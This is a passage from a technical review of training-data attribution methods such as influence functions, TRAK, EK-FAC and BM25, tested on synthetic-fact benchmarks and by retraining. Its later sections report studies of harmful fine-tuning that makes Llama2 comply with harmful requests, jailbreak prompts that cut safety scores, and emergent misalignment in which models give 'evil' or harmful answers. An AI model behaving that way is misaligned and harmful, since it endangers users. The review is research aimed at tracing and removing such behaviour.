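Yu and colleagues tested these choices on the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), their collection of invented facts for fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B. Its first task, Function Bindings, contains the made-up functions that always return the same token. Documents about a function are roughly 250 tokens long and take forms such as tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets. Each distractor is a single line of about 12 tokens that copies the query's format and ends in the answer token of one of these functions.

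The second task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sending objects to one of two queues. One rule might send luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other luggage to the Cedar queue. Whether the luggage is torn, heavy or locked makes no difference. Queries use a new noun and a new combination of properties. With 50 documents per rule, the models answered 96% of these queries correctly.

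The benchmark varies the number of documents per fact, the number of facts, and whether there are distractors. In Function Bindings with 50 facts, raising the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 cut TRAK's recall from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors cut TRAK's recall to almost zero, regardless of the number of documents. The number of facts mattered less for most methods, but with ten documents per fact, raising it from 50 to 100 cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22.

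Redundancy may not be the only cause of the first decline. Each run without distractors lasted about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. Much of TRAK's decline comes from compression, because it projected every gradient to 4,000 dimensions while the number of documents grew to 2,500. With 126,976 dimensions, its recall at 50 documents per fact was 0.51.

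TRAK's failure on distractors shows how much the factor $1-p$ can matter. TRAK computes log-odds gradients but multiplies each document's score by one minus its average token probability, which makes the score more like one computed with cross-entropy. This multiplier was 0.007–0.009 for the memorized fact documents and about 0.17–0.20 for the distractors, so the distractors got roughly 19 to 29 times as much weight.

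The table shows recall before and after switching to log-odds and keeping only the top ten tokens. The values are averaged over different numbers of documents per fact, with 50 facts. The TRAK variant here compresses each layer separately, which makes token scores possible. Its "after" values omit the multiplier.

| Recall, before → after | Function Bindings | With distractors | Rule Routings |
|---|---|---|---|
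| Dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TRAK, by layer | 0.62 → 0.87 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

With both changes, the dot product did as well as EK-FAC on Function Bindings, so the choice of loss and tokens mattered far more there than the Hessian. On Rule Routings, EK-FAC still did clearly better.

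Using earlier checkpoints helped much less than changing the loss. On Function Bindings, TracIn with eight checkpoints had a recall of 0.21 under cross-entropy and, even without selecting tokens, 1.00 with log-odds. Earlier checkpoints may have helped less because the models had already learned many of the relevant tokens by the first one, an eighth of the way through training.

### Why RepSim fails here and BM25 succeeds

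RepSim found almost none of the right documents in CATT, although it did best on Li and colleagues' category tasks, where the right examples resemble the query. CATT's distractors have the same format as the query, while its fact documents are written in a different one, so RepSim almost always ranked the distractors above the fact documents.

BM25 succeeds because the query and the right documents share a function's rare name or a rule's property words. Both results therefore depend heavily on which features the benchmark's designers let the texts share.

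### What each change contributes

Yu and colleagues give results for one setting that uses the dot product, with distractors and 50 documents for each of 50 facts. Recall was 0.01 under cross-entropy with all tokens. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, replacing cross-entropy with log-odds raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

Much of the problem in this setting comes from document length, though they conclude that averaging over the whole document dilutes the evidence. The average divides by the number of tokens, which favours a 12-token distractor over a 250-token document. Summing the log-odds scores of all tokens instead of averaging them raised average recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85 for the dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Without distractors, where documents have similar lengths, the dot product reached 0.99 with log-odds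 and no token selection.

Token selection still helps on Rule Routings after the switch to log-odds, raising recall from 0.22 to 0.31 for the dot product and from 0.48 to 0.55 for EK-FAC. Under ordinary cross-entropy, it also raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.06 to 0.87 with distractors, but did little for the other methods.

The token scores suggest why log-odds works. For one query about a rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores in a relevant document to item names and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the names of the queues and ranked the same document 12th. On Function Bindings, answer tokens appeared among the top ten 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance with log-odds, and 0.2 to 1.3 times as often with cross-entropy.

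The score may therefore partly reflect how often a document mentions the answer. A distractor contains the answer token only once, while a tutorial or cheat sheet may repeat it in code, tables and prose. Adding distractors that repeat the answer several times would test this.

### Checking the change by retraining

FTRACE-TREX provides a check that doesn't depend on labels. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter text-to-text model, on 1.56 million examples made from sentences with a missing part. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the documents it ranked highest for those facts and fine-tuned the pretrained model again. The largest removal, 11,522 documents, was under 1% of the data. When nothing was removed, retrained models correctly answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions about these facts.

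| Drop in accuracy after the largest removal (percentage points) | Original score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| Dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |

Log-odds helped every method, while token selection made little difference.

The retraining results also cast doubt on FTRACE-TREX's labels. Removing all the documents that its annotations list as stating the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of those documents, lowered accuracy by 15 points. The best EK-FAC selection contained only 28% of them. A retrieval test with these labels would therefore have ranked BM25 above EK-FAC, even though removing EK-FAC's selection lowered accuracy the most.

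Some of the removed documents probably taught the model how to answer a type of question rather than a particular fact. After the log-odds removals, accuracy on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, fell by 8 to 15 points, while accuracy on facts with different relations changed by at most 4 points. The drop on the 50 chosen facts was still about three times the drop on other facts with the same relation.

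CATT covers only single-token answers. With longer answers, log-odds would also change the relative weight of the query's tokens, so it could change rankings in ways that CATT doesn't test. CATT's facts are synthetic, and teaching them to the models lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. A user must also choose $k$ without knowing the right documents, and the best value was larger for rules than for functions.

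Log-odds also gives more weight to tokens that are easy to predict for uninteresting reasons. On FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues had to leave out the formatting tokens that appear in every answer. They didn't test either change on labelled groups like Li and colleagues', so it's unclear how many of those failures the changes would fix.

### When a few large gradients dominate

Cross-entropy can also cause the opposite problem, in which a few poorly predicted examples have such large gradients that they rank highly for many unrelated queries. In *RelatIF* (2020), Barshan and colleagues listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places but contained only 4,869 different images. On average, the classifier gave the correct labels of these images a probability of only 0.51.

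RelatIF divides an example's influence score by the length of its estimated effect on the parameters, $\|H^{-1}g_m\|$. Without the Hessian, this gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. RelatIF favours examples whose effect on the query is large relative to their overall effect on the model. When Barshan and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked example for 100 test images and retrained, the changes were about ten times smaller for RelatIF's choices. Normalization can therefore make a list more specific to the query but worse at identifying the examples with the largest leave-one-out effects.

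Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, argued that normalizing a whole example isn't enough, because a few tokens can dominate its gradient. Their adjusted influence function scales each token's gradient to length one before adding them up:

$$g_q^\top\sum_t\frac{g_{m,t}}{\|g_{m,t}\|}.$$

The full version also scales the sum to length one. The test used language models fine-tuned on biographies of invented people and checked whether the top-ranked text for a leaked birthday or address was that person's biography. On a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the dot product was right 6% of the time, cosine similarity 12%, RelatIF 22%, and token-level normalization 94%. Retraining without individual biographies supported the labels for every correct answer.

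Liu and Yang credit this to reducing the weight of large gradients, whose influence they found existing methods overestimate. Some of the success of token-level normalization may also come from restoring the weight of well-learned tokens. A token's cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, so they are identical once scaled to length one. Normalizing each token's gradient therefore removes the factor $1-p$. Cosine similarity still weights the tokens within each document by this factor, which may be why it helped so little.

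The second dataset required a reasoning step, such as working out a birthday from the name of a festival. The full method's accuracy on the same GPT-2 model fell to 50%. But the labels matched the retraining results for only 13% of correct answers, so accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence of whether the method finds influential examples.

In a third test, on ordinary Chinese text, most of the large gradients came from the first few tokens of each passage, presumably because the model had little context from which to predict them. Cosine similarity, RelatIF and EK-FAC traced a passage to its own training copy about as well as Liu and Yang's method when the query included those tokens. When the query began later in the passage, only Liu and Yang's method kept its accuracy.

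### What normalization favours instead

Normalizing the gradient of a whole example remains common. Schoenegger and Roth's comparison included raw gradients, unit-length gradients and gradients rescaled as in the Adam optimizer. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, divides EK-FAC scores by the length of the training gradient so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate.

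One side effect is that very short texts tend to score higher. Suppose every token's gradient has length 1, one token's gradient points in the same direction as the query's, and the others are orthogonal to it and to each other. The cosine between the text's gradient and the query's is then $1/\sqrt n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. A four-token fragment containing the matching token scores 0.5, while a 100-token passage containing the same token scores 0.1.

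Sindlinger and colleagues found this pattern when they used normalized scores to trace facts. On average, 22% of the ten top-ranked sentences for each fact were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. They attribute this to normalization. The same preference may explain why TrackStar, which normalizes each document's gradient, still ranked CATT's short distractors highly after both changes, though Yu and colleagues did not verify this.

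Normalization also can't help when the gradient's direction reflects the wrong feature. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice, and JSON (a structured data format). They computed gradients for the answer tokens only and measured the average cosine between datasets, corrected for variation within each dataset. Across eight models, the cosine was about 0.4 for different benchmarks with similar answer formats, but near zero for the same questions with different types of answer.

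Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in training data chosen by LESS, a selection method that uses cosine similarity to keep long answers from dominating. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS selected examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data.

The scores may still be right about the loss, because training on multiple-choice answers may well help a model answer other multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues did not retrain models to check this. But a user who wants to know where a model learned a fact could get a list of examples that only taught it the answer format. Asking the same question in two formats and comparing the top-ranked examples is a quick way to look for this problem.

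## From predicted loss to observed behaviour

An attribution score predicts a change in loss, but its users usually want to explain a model's behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. Li and colleagues consider this mismatch the most fundamental reason why influence functions fail on language models. They argue that the functions measure changes in a model's parameters, which need not track changes in its behaviour.

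### Distance between the weights

Their evidence comes from the harmful-data task, in which they fine-tuned Llama2 models on benign, harmful or mixed data. They compared the models' parameters and attack success, which is the share of harmful requests a model complied with.

| Models compared | Distance between parameters | Difference in attack success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.13 | 0.24 |
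| Original and harmful | 0.13 | 90.71 |
| Original and mixed | 0.11 | 90.24 |
| Benign and harmful | 0.18 | 90.47 |
| Benign and mixed | 0.16 | 90.00 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only harmful fine-tuning made the model unsafe, so the distance moved doesn't predict behaviour. Influence functions use the direction of the move as well. If fine-tuning shifts the parameters by $\Delta$, the query's loss changes to first order by $g_q^\top\Delta$, which depends only on how far the parameters moved along the query's gradient, not on the total distance. The distances in the table imply that the benign and harmful moves were nearly perpendicular, at about 88 degrees, so one could easily tell them apart using a gradient.

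The mixed model behaves like the harmful model, although it is as far from that model as from the benign one. A single direction could still control the behaviour. Suppose the three models moved as follows in four directions, and only the first affects whether the model complies.

| Model | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.128 |
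| Harmful | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

These invented shifts reproduce all six measured distances to two decimal places. Suppose the loss on a harmful answer has a gradient of −20 in the first direction and zero in the others. Then, to first order, this loss falls by 1 in the harmful and mixed models and stays the same in the benign one. Influence functions could work perfectly in this case, so the distances are not evidence that influence functions fail. A better test would project the three real shifts onto the loss gradients for held-out harmful answers and check whether the projections separate the models.

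### When the loss changes but the answer doesn't

A large change in loss can still leave behaviour unchanged, while a small one can alter it. Suppose a model always writes the more likely of two openings, one that complies with a request and one that refuses it. Raising the probability of complying from 0.40 to 0.49 lowers the loss on the compliant answer by 0.20, but the model still refuses. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss by only 0.04, but the model now complies. Averaging over many queries reduces this problem because some queries will be close to the threshold. However, the loss is also measured on one particular wording, and a model can comply or refuse in many other ways.

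Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether they could use influence scores to change how often a model *abstains*, or declines to answer a question it can't reliably resolve. Their differentiable target was the average log-probability of short abstaining replies to 300 questions. To measure behaviour, they let the retrained models answer other questions freely and used a separate language model to judge whether they abstained in each answer.

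They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 instruction examples. For each model, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC and took the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, each 2.5% of the data. They then deleted one of these sets or doubled its weight, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. As a control, they did the same with random sets.

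Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples or deleting the lowest-scoring ones should have made the models abstain more. But the effects were unstable during training, were not reliably larger than those of the random sets, and sometimes made the models abstain less. Larger weights and larger sets, up to 5% of the data, didn't consistently increase the effects.

Several explanations fit this result. The scores may have predicted the loss incorrectly, reweighting 2.5% of the data may have had too small an effect to detect, or the log-probabilities may have changed as predicted without changing how often the models abstained. Measuring the original target in the retrained models would help to distinguish these explanations. If the target changed as predicted but the abstention rate did not, the problem would be the choice of target.

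### Rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues also kept the selected instructions but replaced their responses with abstentions, which worked much better. The table shows *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

| Recall (%) | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
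| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the responses to comply instead made the models abstain less, and rewriting the selected examples again had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. Part of the gain from rewriting responses to abstain came from the models abstaining too often. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the lowest-scoring examples this way, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%.

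Deleting an example removes its gradient, while rewriting it also adds the gradient of the new response. Suppose two examples have influences of 2 and −2 on abstention, and rewriting either one to abstain would give it an influence of 3. Deleting them would change the total by −2 and 2 respectively, while rewriting them would change it by 1 and 5. This fits the results for three of the four models, where rewriting the lowest-scoring examples had the largest effect. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with the new responses, the scores of the lowest-scoring examples also changed the most.

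The rewriting results show that EK-FAC selected instructions where changing the response affects abstention, but they don't show that the original responses had the effects it predicted. One of the highest-scoring examples pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. One of the lowest-scoring pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison. Both instructions are natural ones for teaching a model to abstain, although the examples' scores have opposite signs.

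On OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC's selections also beat those of TRAK, gradient similarity and a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe did poorly when the new responses abstained, probably because many of the examples it selected already had responses that abstained. The comparison did not include BM25 or text embeddings, so a simple search for instructions that resemble the 300 questions might have worked just as well. Selections made with OLMo2-1B were generally still better than random ones on the other three models, which suggests that much of their value comes from the instructions rather than from anything specific to one model.

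A test on safety refusals gave similar but less consistent results. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, OLMo2-7B had a safety score of 0.841. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have increased refusals lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that should have reduced refusals raised it to 0.863. Rewriting had larger effects, but the choice of instructions didn't always matter. On a set of jailbreak prompts, compliant responses to random instructions lowered the safety score from 0.792 to 0.346, and compliant responses to the highest-scoring instructions lowered it to 0.334.

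### When either of two examples is enough

Deleting an influential example may also leave the model's behaviour unchanged because another example teaches the same thing. Suppose a training set contains two copies of an example that teaches a one-token answer, and the model gives that answer whenever its probability is above 0.5, which means log-odds above 0. The answer's log-odds are −2 without either copy, and each copy adds 3. Deleting one copy lowers the log-odds from 4 to 1, so the model still gives the answer. It stops only if both copies are deleted.

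| Copies in the training data | Log-odds | Probability of the answer | Loss | Does the model give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | No |

Removing either copy leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but removing both eliminates it. The loss is somewhat more informative, because it rises by 0.30 when one copy is removed. But the two single-copy effects add up to only 0.59, while removing both copies raises the loss by 2.11. A first-order estimate at the full model is even less accurate, predicting a rise of 0.054 for each copy, or 0.11 for both.

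If a behaviour persists after the top-ranked examples are removed, the ranking may be wrong, or it may be right but the remaining data may contain enough similar examples to produce the behaviour.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published a removal test on ordinary fine-tuning data with no planted source. They began with OLMo 3 7B after *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that used 100 billion tokens and focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo 3's own fine-tuning data.

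They studied seven behaviours that appeared stronger after fine-tuning: using bold type and other markup, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. For each, they ranked the training examples in four ways:

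- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on a set of target queries.
- A probe looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates responses with and without the behaviour.
- An activation method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each example with how it had shifted them on queries that elicit the behaviour.
- A language model read each example and graded it.

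Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of each ranking, retrained, and graded the new model's answers to 100 questions per behaviour. Removing the top 10% worked no better than removing a random 10%, except for refusals. Removing the top 25% was also mostly no better than removing a random 25%. One apparent success, using the probe for ethical frameworks, came from a run that had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant. For the both-sides behaviour, they also used the language model's grades to remove progressively more data, and the behaviour declined no faster than with random removal.

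The most surprising result is that removing about 2,500 examples with any of the methods did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". It would help to know how many of the 50 each method removed. Deleting all 50 would be a simple check.

To test whether the methods could find a known source, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture causes *emergent misalignment*, in which bad examples from one narrow area make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used each method to choose half of the data to remove, then retrained the model on the rest.

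| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the bad examples removed (%) | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random | 50.3 | 13.9 |
| EK-FAC | 70.8 | 12.2 |
| Activation shift | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| Probe | 76.4 | 2.7 |
| Language model | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| True labels | 100 | 0.0 |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Removing more bad examples doesn't guarantee that misalignment will fall further, perhaps because some bad examples matter much more than others. With 800 answers per model, sampling error alone would not explain the difference, but variation between training runs might.

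In this test, EK-FAC barely beat random removal even though the misalignment had a known source, so its failure on OLMo's ordinary behaviours is weak evidence that no small set of examples is responsible for them. The failures of the probe and the language model are stronger evidence, because both methods nearly eliminated the planted misalignment. But the language model was told to ignore each example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference and uncritical agreement, which seems better suited to finding the source of bad advice than the source of bold type.

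### Support from earlier training

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for why filtering failed. The model may have learned these behaviours from weak signals spread across many fine-tuning examples, or it may have acquired them before fine-tuning, which only made it act more consistently like an assistant.

To investigate, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. The behaviours still appeared, except that refusals did not increase, and bold type and validating feelings were weaker. This test is more informative than removing the top-ranked examples, because training only on code leaves out nearly all of the ordinary conversations. If a behaviour still appears at full strength, redundancy among those conversations can't be the whole explanation. The coding examples must be enough to bring it out, either by teaching it indirectly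 or by eliciting something the model had already learned.

The mid-trained model's answers support the second possibility. Judges rated only 14.5% of them as usable assistant replies, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's responses with "Okay," or considered only the usable ones, its results were closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. Much of the apparent effect of fine-tuning may therefore come from the model staying on task.

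They also repeated parts of the study with a version of OLMo 3 that had been pretrained but not mid-trained. After four times as much fine-tuning, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering was somewhat more effective on this model, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the data. Training on one narrow subject also reproduced the behaviours less fully than it had after mid-training. Both differences suggest that the behaviours come partly from mid-training. But filtering still had a limited effect, so they must also come from pretraining, from examples that the methods missed, or from weak signals spread throughout the data.

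Refusals are the clearest case of a behaviour with an identifiable source in the fine-tuning data. Training on code alone didn't increase them, and removing the highest-ranked examples reduced them. When Rosser and Lee added the 25% of examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusals returned. Validating feelings is harder to explain. Other tests suggested that fine-tuning had taught it, but filtering usually didn't remove it.

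The evidence on bold type is also uncertain. Rosser and Lee report that removing bold markup from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used it. In a quick replication, a reader found that removing it from the right examples did reduce that share. The reader also found that the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers when given a chat template, far more than in the original study, but cautioned that the replication might have used different kinds of questions. Another reader proposed that fine-tuning strengthens a whole persona, through features spread across the text in ways that people can't easily recognize. This would explain why filtering fails, but it is hard to test without first identifying those features.

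A score over fine-tuning examples can't assign credit to pretraining, but it still ranks some example first for every query. A user can check how much fine-tuning contributed by measuring the query's loss before and after it. If the loss falls only from 0.30 to 0.25, the fine-tuning examples together account for a reduction of just 0.05. Another useful control is to fine-tune the same base model on unrelated data. If the behaviour still appears, the top-ranked examples may be relevant to it but not necessary.

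### Relevant sentences without the target property

Sindlinger and colleagues had similar problems even when they controlled the pretraining data. Before retraining, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities if it was rare. For 3,221 facts with at least ten supporting sentences in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the about 660 facts the original model knew, the retrained model missed 261 and still got about 400 right.

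Removing the obvious sources of a fact was often not enough to remove the fact. Some of these facts may have survived because the filter missed other names for the entities. The model may also have inferred answers from related facts or from how often an answer appears. The multiple-choice test may also have become easier, since a model trained without Warsaw is less likely to choose it wrongly in questions about other capitals.

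For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues found that only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. Grammar queries had similar near misses. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may support "the boy hurt himself" without containing a reflexive, because both sentences depend on matching a pronoun to a noun.

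Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that most of these examples are relevant even though they lack the target property. That seems reasonable, but a relevant example may not have a causal effect. A sentence about Paris might lower the query's loss by making "Paris" a more likely answer to many questions, or it might rank highly only because it shares a word with the query. Their retraining experiment removed sentences based on content, so it tested the effect of the chosen property rather than the effect of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences. A more direct test would compare removing K-FAC's single-entity sentences with removing other sentences about the same entity. Labels based on content can also miss examples that have a causal effect, as the FTRACE-TREX removals suggest.

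### Replacing the query's loss with a concept

Someone who cares about a general trait, such as malice, can avoid tying the score to the exact wording of one answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, represent a trait as a direction $v$ in the model's activations. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations at a chosen layer for a test input $x$, the trait's activation is $f_v(x)=v^\top a(x)$. They replace the query's loss with this value. With the sign chosen so that a positive score marks an example that strengthens the trait, the score is

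$$-\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}g_m.$$

The Hessian and the training gradients are the same as in an ordinary influence function. Only the target is different, but this changed the ranking a lot. On three of four datasets, the two scores had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.45.

In one example, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending violence, but it also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by features from a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Ordinary influence highlighted groups related to legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept-based score highlighted historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. They note that the top concept-based group had a score nearly 2,000 times as high, but this ratio means little because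 one score measures changes in activation and the other changes in loss.

To test causation, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics, depending on the dataset. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples and retrained the models. Ordinary influence functions worked, but the concept-based score worked better. On the insecure-code dataset, training on a small set of the examples this score ranked highest made the model about ten times as "evil" as training on all the data, according to a language-model judge.

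These results are more encouraging for influence functions than Rosser and Lee's, even though both studies used EK-FAC on emergent misalignment. The models, data and queries all differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Neither kind of test involves much competition from earlier training, because the base models rarely show the harmful behaviour and the researchers added its source themselves.

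Kowal and colleagues also derive scores that need less compute by replacing the Hessian with the identity and simplifying further. The simplest, Vector Filter, is the projection of a training example's activations onto $v$. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the concept-based influence score, a figure that excludes the time needed to fit the Hessian. Vector Filter worked well when the training data resembled the evaluation questions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, where the link to an "evil" persona is much less obvious.

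On OASST1, a real collection of assistant conversations, Vector Filter did best, although it computes no gradients. Fine-tuning a base model on all the data raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The concept-based influence score did slightly worse than ordinary influence when selecting very small subsets and better when selecting more than 10% of the data. A concept can therefore be a better target than the loss on one answer, but these results give little reason to compute gradients when the training examples display the trait openly.
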